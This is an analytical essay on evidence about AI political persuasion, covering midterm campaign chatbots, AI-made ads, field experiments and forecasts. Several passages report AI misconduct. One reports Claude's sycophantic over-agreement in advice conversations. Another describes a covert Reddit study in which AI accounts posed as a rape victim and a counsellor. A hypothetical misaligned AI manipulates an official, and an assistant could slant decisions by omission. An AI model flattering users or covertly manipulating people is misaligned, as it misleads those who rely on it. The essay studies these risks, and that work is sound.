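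### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections initiated contact with voters. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, describes using AI chatbots to text voters. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with the chatbot. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, said it had sent over 3 million texts and started more than 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts.

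In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites these response rates as evidence that AI canvassing didn't work. He also reports that 10–20% of the people who replied to one campaign stayed for an hour or more. That figure comes from Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, and describes people who reply to such chatbots in general. It may also overstate their attention, because an hour-long text exchange can include long gaps.

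A low response rate limits the total effect, but it doesn't measure how the conversations affected the people who replied. Suppose they raised support for Parsi by ten percentage points among his 400 repliers. That would be a large effect on the repliers, but the 40 extra supporters would add only 0.17 points across everyone he texted. The campaign's records would look the same if the conversations had no effect.

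A campaign also can't learn much by checking how its repliers voted, because people willing to chat with a candidate's bot probably differ from those who ignore it. It could instead text a random part of its list and compare it with the rest, but it would need about 1.3 million people in each group to detect a 0.17-point average effect with 80% power. A placebo design needs far fewer people. The chatbot would text everyone but discuss something neutral with a random half of those who reply, and both halves would later get a separate survey about the race. About 400 repliers per group would be enough to detect a ten-point effect, if they all answered the survey. Parsi's campaign had only half that many in total, but Vector had more than forty times as many as it would need.

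### Advertisements made with AI

Campaigns spent far more on advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that at least $187 million went to AI-made advertisements, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

The evidence doesn't fully support the headline. The article relies mainly on strategists and voters, who say the advertisements were forgettable or absurd. One advertisement showed the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians hiding in a Trojan horse. People can be poor judges of what influenced them, and many of the races would have been lost with any advertisement.

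In Texas, Ken Paxton won one election and lost another while his side used AI-made advertisements. One showed John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton beat Cornyn in the Republican primary. His campaign and supporters then made several about the Democrat James Talarico, who beat Paxton in the general election. Neither result shows what effect the advertisements had, because nobody knows how Paxton would have done without them.

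Tadepalli argues more carefully from the polls that if AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans, who did most of the spending, should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. That makes a very large effect less likely, but a four-point polling error could easily hide an effect like the 0.7 points that ordinary advertisements had in the 2016 experiments. The final polls would also have already reflected any persuasion that happened before them.

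These advertisements are weak evidence about chatbots. A campaign that uses AI to draw a Trojan horse saves money on animation, but viewers still see a short message that can't respond to them. To measure the effect of using AI, researchers would need to show some voters the AI-made version, others a conventional version of the same message, and others neither.

Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that those five failed, but OpenAI could report only the operations it caught. An operation with a large real audience may look less suspicious than one that replies to its own posts.

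### Why sceptics expect small effects

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by Tadepalli that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Several researchers and writers doubt that such a skill would make as much difference as it sounds. Their case can be set out as an argument with three premises:

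1. Skilled people who try to change attitudes outside the laboratory usually achieve little.
2. The main limit is the audience's attention and existing views, rather than the persuader's skill.
3. AI does not remove that limit.

If all three are true, AI persuasion will also have small effects.

Tadepalli focuses on attention. People in a study have volunteered for a long conversation and probably don't hold their views very strongly, whereas a canvasser has to get someone's attention before they close the door. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies AI's social effects at Oxford, accepts the experimental results and calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing an established view is harder still.

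The psychologists Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier come to a similar conclusion from research on how people evaluate information. They argue that people compare what they hear with what they already believe and consider whether to trust the source, which makes them much less gullible than commentators assume. On this view, producing more or better propaganda has limited value when few people are looking for it.

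David Rand, a senior author on the election study, which found large effects, accepts part of this case. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), he cautions that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them.

### How much people achieve in the field

The first premise holds for late general-election campaigning, where contact persuades about one voter in 800. It is less true of people an audience chooses to follow. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a five-month field experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45. They encouraged some participants to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube before and after the 2024 election. Some creators made mostly political videos, while others covered subjects such as food or fashion and only occasionally mentioned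 politics.

Around the election, participants who followed either kind of creator held more liberal policy views than a group that followed entirely non-political creators, by about 0.1 standard deviations. This was partly because the non-political group became more conservative. In January, when participants chose causes to give money to, both kinds of creators shifted donations towards liberal causes by about ten percentage points, or 0.15 standard deviations. The shift also appeared in comparison with people who had received no recommendations. Neither kind of creator made participants more likely to vote.

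These effects are bigger than those of most campaigning, but the main results come from participants who could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political content. They watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator, far more than people who received only the recommendations. Chmel and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against the claim that people can't persuade much outside the laboratory, and they support the claim that attention is what limits them.

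Their results also make Kalla's more surprising. Participants found the creators who rarely discussed politics more trustworthy, and those creators probably had a larger effect per political video. A chatbot that helps with everyday tasks and occasionally argues about a policy has a similar mix of content, but its effect was about a third as large. The creators had five months rather than the chatbot's two, and they could choose when to talk about politics.

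### Skill matters once people are listening

Persuasion depends on who does the persuading, as well as on attention and existing views. When people were already listening, AI persuaded them more than expert debaters did. Existing views can also change, at least for a few minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

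The AI's lead also did not come entirely from people who knew nothing about the issue. It was 7.0 points for people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points for those at the 75th. This is some evidence against Tadepalli's suggestion that the experiments work because participants' beliefs are weak, though people with strong convictions may still have stayed out of the study. The American election experiment fits his suggestion better, because views of Trump and Harris moved by only two to four points.

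Altay and Mercier's account of human judgement could also support either side. Costello and colleagues note that people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, which may help explain why mass persuasion is difficult. But people who recognise strong arguments should be easier to persuade with better ones. They can also mistake invented evidence for strong evidence, as people did when models argued for conspiracy theories.

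The average effect of a persuasion campaign depends on the share of people who listen multiplied by how far they move, so greater skill makes only a limited difference when few people listen. If 1.7% of voters reply to a text and a debater moves each of them by 8.3 points, the average shift among everyone texted is 0.14 points. Replacing the debater with an AI that moves them by 12.9 points raises the average to 0.22 points. Doubling the response rate with the same debater would raise it to 0.28 points.

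AI also makes persuasion cheaper, but the cost of reaching people limits the savings. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with this cost included, AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. With a million dollars, a campaign could persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. That could matter in a close race, but a canvassing organisation could achieve the same gain with a bigger budget.

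### Conversations that users start

The third premise, that AI can't get past the shortage of attention, is the most doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. These people start the conversations themselves, so a chatbot doesn't have to seek their attention the way a canvasser does.

These conversations are often personal. Users seek life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, according to an internal OpenAI document cited in Главком's *Штучний інтелект втрутився в особисте життя мільйонів*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report. Anthropic analyzed a million Claude conversations and found that users asked for personal guidance in about 6% of them. A person who asks whether to leave a job or a partner is paying attention and may act on the answer.

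Advice of this kind can influence people without arguing against them. Anthropic found that Claude agreed too readily with users in 9% of the conversations that sought advice and 25% of those about relationships. Someone who hears that their suspicions about a partner are justified may become more certain of them. Experiments in which a model argues against people's views don't measure this effect, so 0.034 is not a general figure for how much chatbots influence their users.

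For politics, the main obstacle is that users choose the subject and a commercial chatbot usually isn't trying to persuade them. CITP had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions in their own accounts during the last days before the midterms. ChatGPT told the user outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers. Answers can be slanted without giving such advice, and CITP found that ChatGPT's answers varied with who was asking. But the audit didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

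An experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView shows how persuasive AI might be when people want to argue. Users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies without telling anyone, then abandoned the study after a public outcry. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the AI accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

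The result has never been formally published. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the accounts' tactics, cites it from an anonymous extended abstract. A percentile also doesn't show how many people changed their minds, because an account can outrank nearly everyone on a forum where most replies persuade nobody. Still, the experiment shows that covert AI persuasion can work outside a survey. The forum's users were already attentive, and the false identities may have led them to trust the accounts.

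AI conversations may change what willing listeners do, as well as how they answer a questionnaire. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions. But the participants had joined an experiment, so we can't infer from their actions how many people would start such a conversation on their own.

### When small shifts add up

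A small average effect can still matter if it applies to enough people, as with campaign advertisements. Kalla's stealth effect was about one point on a policy question. If a chatbot with 50 million users shifted support for a policy by one point, half a million people would have changed sides.

The shifts would also have to go in the same direction to affect an election. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever view each participant held, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy towards each other. A company or government with a political aim would push everyone one way, and would gain less from people who already agreed. The changes in opinion would also have to affect votes, which Kalla's policy question doesn't measure.

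Persuasion effects may add up across people more easily than over time. The 0.034 estimate is the effect that remained after eight weeks of use, so multiplying it by the number of exposures in a year would wrongly treat it as the effect of just one. If the effects of earlier arguments fade as new ones arrive, the total may level off at a low value. Kalla's result doesn't rule out slow accumulation, because eight weeks is short and the interval is wide. A longer trial with several surveys could show whether the gap between the groups keeps widening.

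### Persuading one person

The sceptical argument also assumes that the average person in a large audience is the one who matters. Someone who wants a law blocked or a safety test waived may need to persuade only one official. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical future AI that targets such an official along with their allies, constituents and social media, so that the official keeps hearing the same view from people they trust.

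Canvassing trials are a poor guide to how an AI assistant might influence an official who uses it. A canvasser has ten minutes with a stranger, while an assistant that summarises the official's documents and drafts their letters has the official's attention all day. It could influence decisions by choosing what to leave out, without making an argument. Lobbying and fraud are closer human comparisons, but the experiments on attitude change tested neither.

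Some people also change far more than the average, like the minority who moved by 40 points or more when GPT-4o argued against a conspiracy theory. An attacker who could try many officials would need only one of them to be that persuadable. But an important decision often needs several people's agreement, and officials have colleagues, records and time to check what they hear. No experiment has tested sustained AI persuasion of someone in such a position, so the case for this danger rests on reasoning about what future systems could do.

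### Forecasting stronger models

Altman's forecast has come true in the narrow sense that models are more persuasive than human experts in text chats without limits on the length and speed of the models' replies. Whether this counts as superhuman persuasion depends on how much persuasion happens in text chats.

Linch's October 2026 assessment for the research organisation Forethought defines persuasion much more broadly, to include deception, building relationships, attracting attention and shaping what large groups of people believe. His best guess is that current AI falls between the median person and the median professional, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. He accepts that models beat experts in experiments but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion he sees in the world.

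That weighting is open to question, because successful persuasion can be hard to detect. The midterm results would have looked much the same whether AI texts had no effect or changed a few thousand votes. Linch's low ranking is easier to defend for the other skills in his definition, because there is little sign that AI can yet build a mass following or negotiate a treaty as well as professionals can.

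Linch also notes that experiments may underestimate the newest models, because academic studies lag behind new releases and researchers can't ethically let a model lie and manipulate as freely as a real attacker would. He compares the Zurich result with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies from the same forum. The OpenAI test measured people's opinions of the arguments, while the Zurich percentile measured changed minds, so the gap between the two is weak evidence that experiments underestimate the models.

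Better arguments alone would not change Kalla's result much. If a future model were twice as persuasive in every conversation but users raised the policy just as rarely, the stealth effect would rise from 0.034 to about 0.07. A model that was better at getting people to talk about the policy could have a much larger effect. Successful creators already do something similar by attracting people with food or comedy and choosing when to bring up politics. Researchers could use Kalla's design to test whether a chatbot can do the same by adding a group whose chatbot raises the policy itself, and recording how many people change the subject or stop using it.
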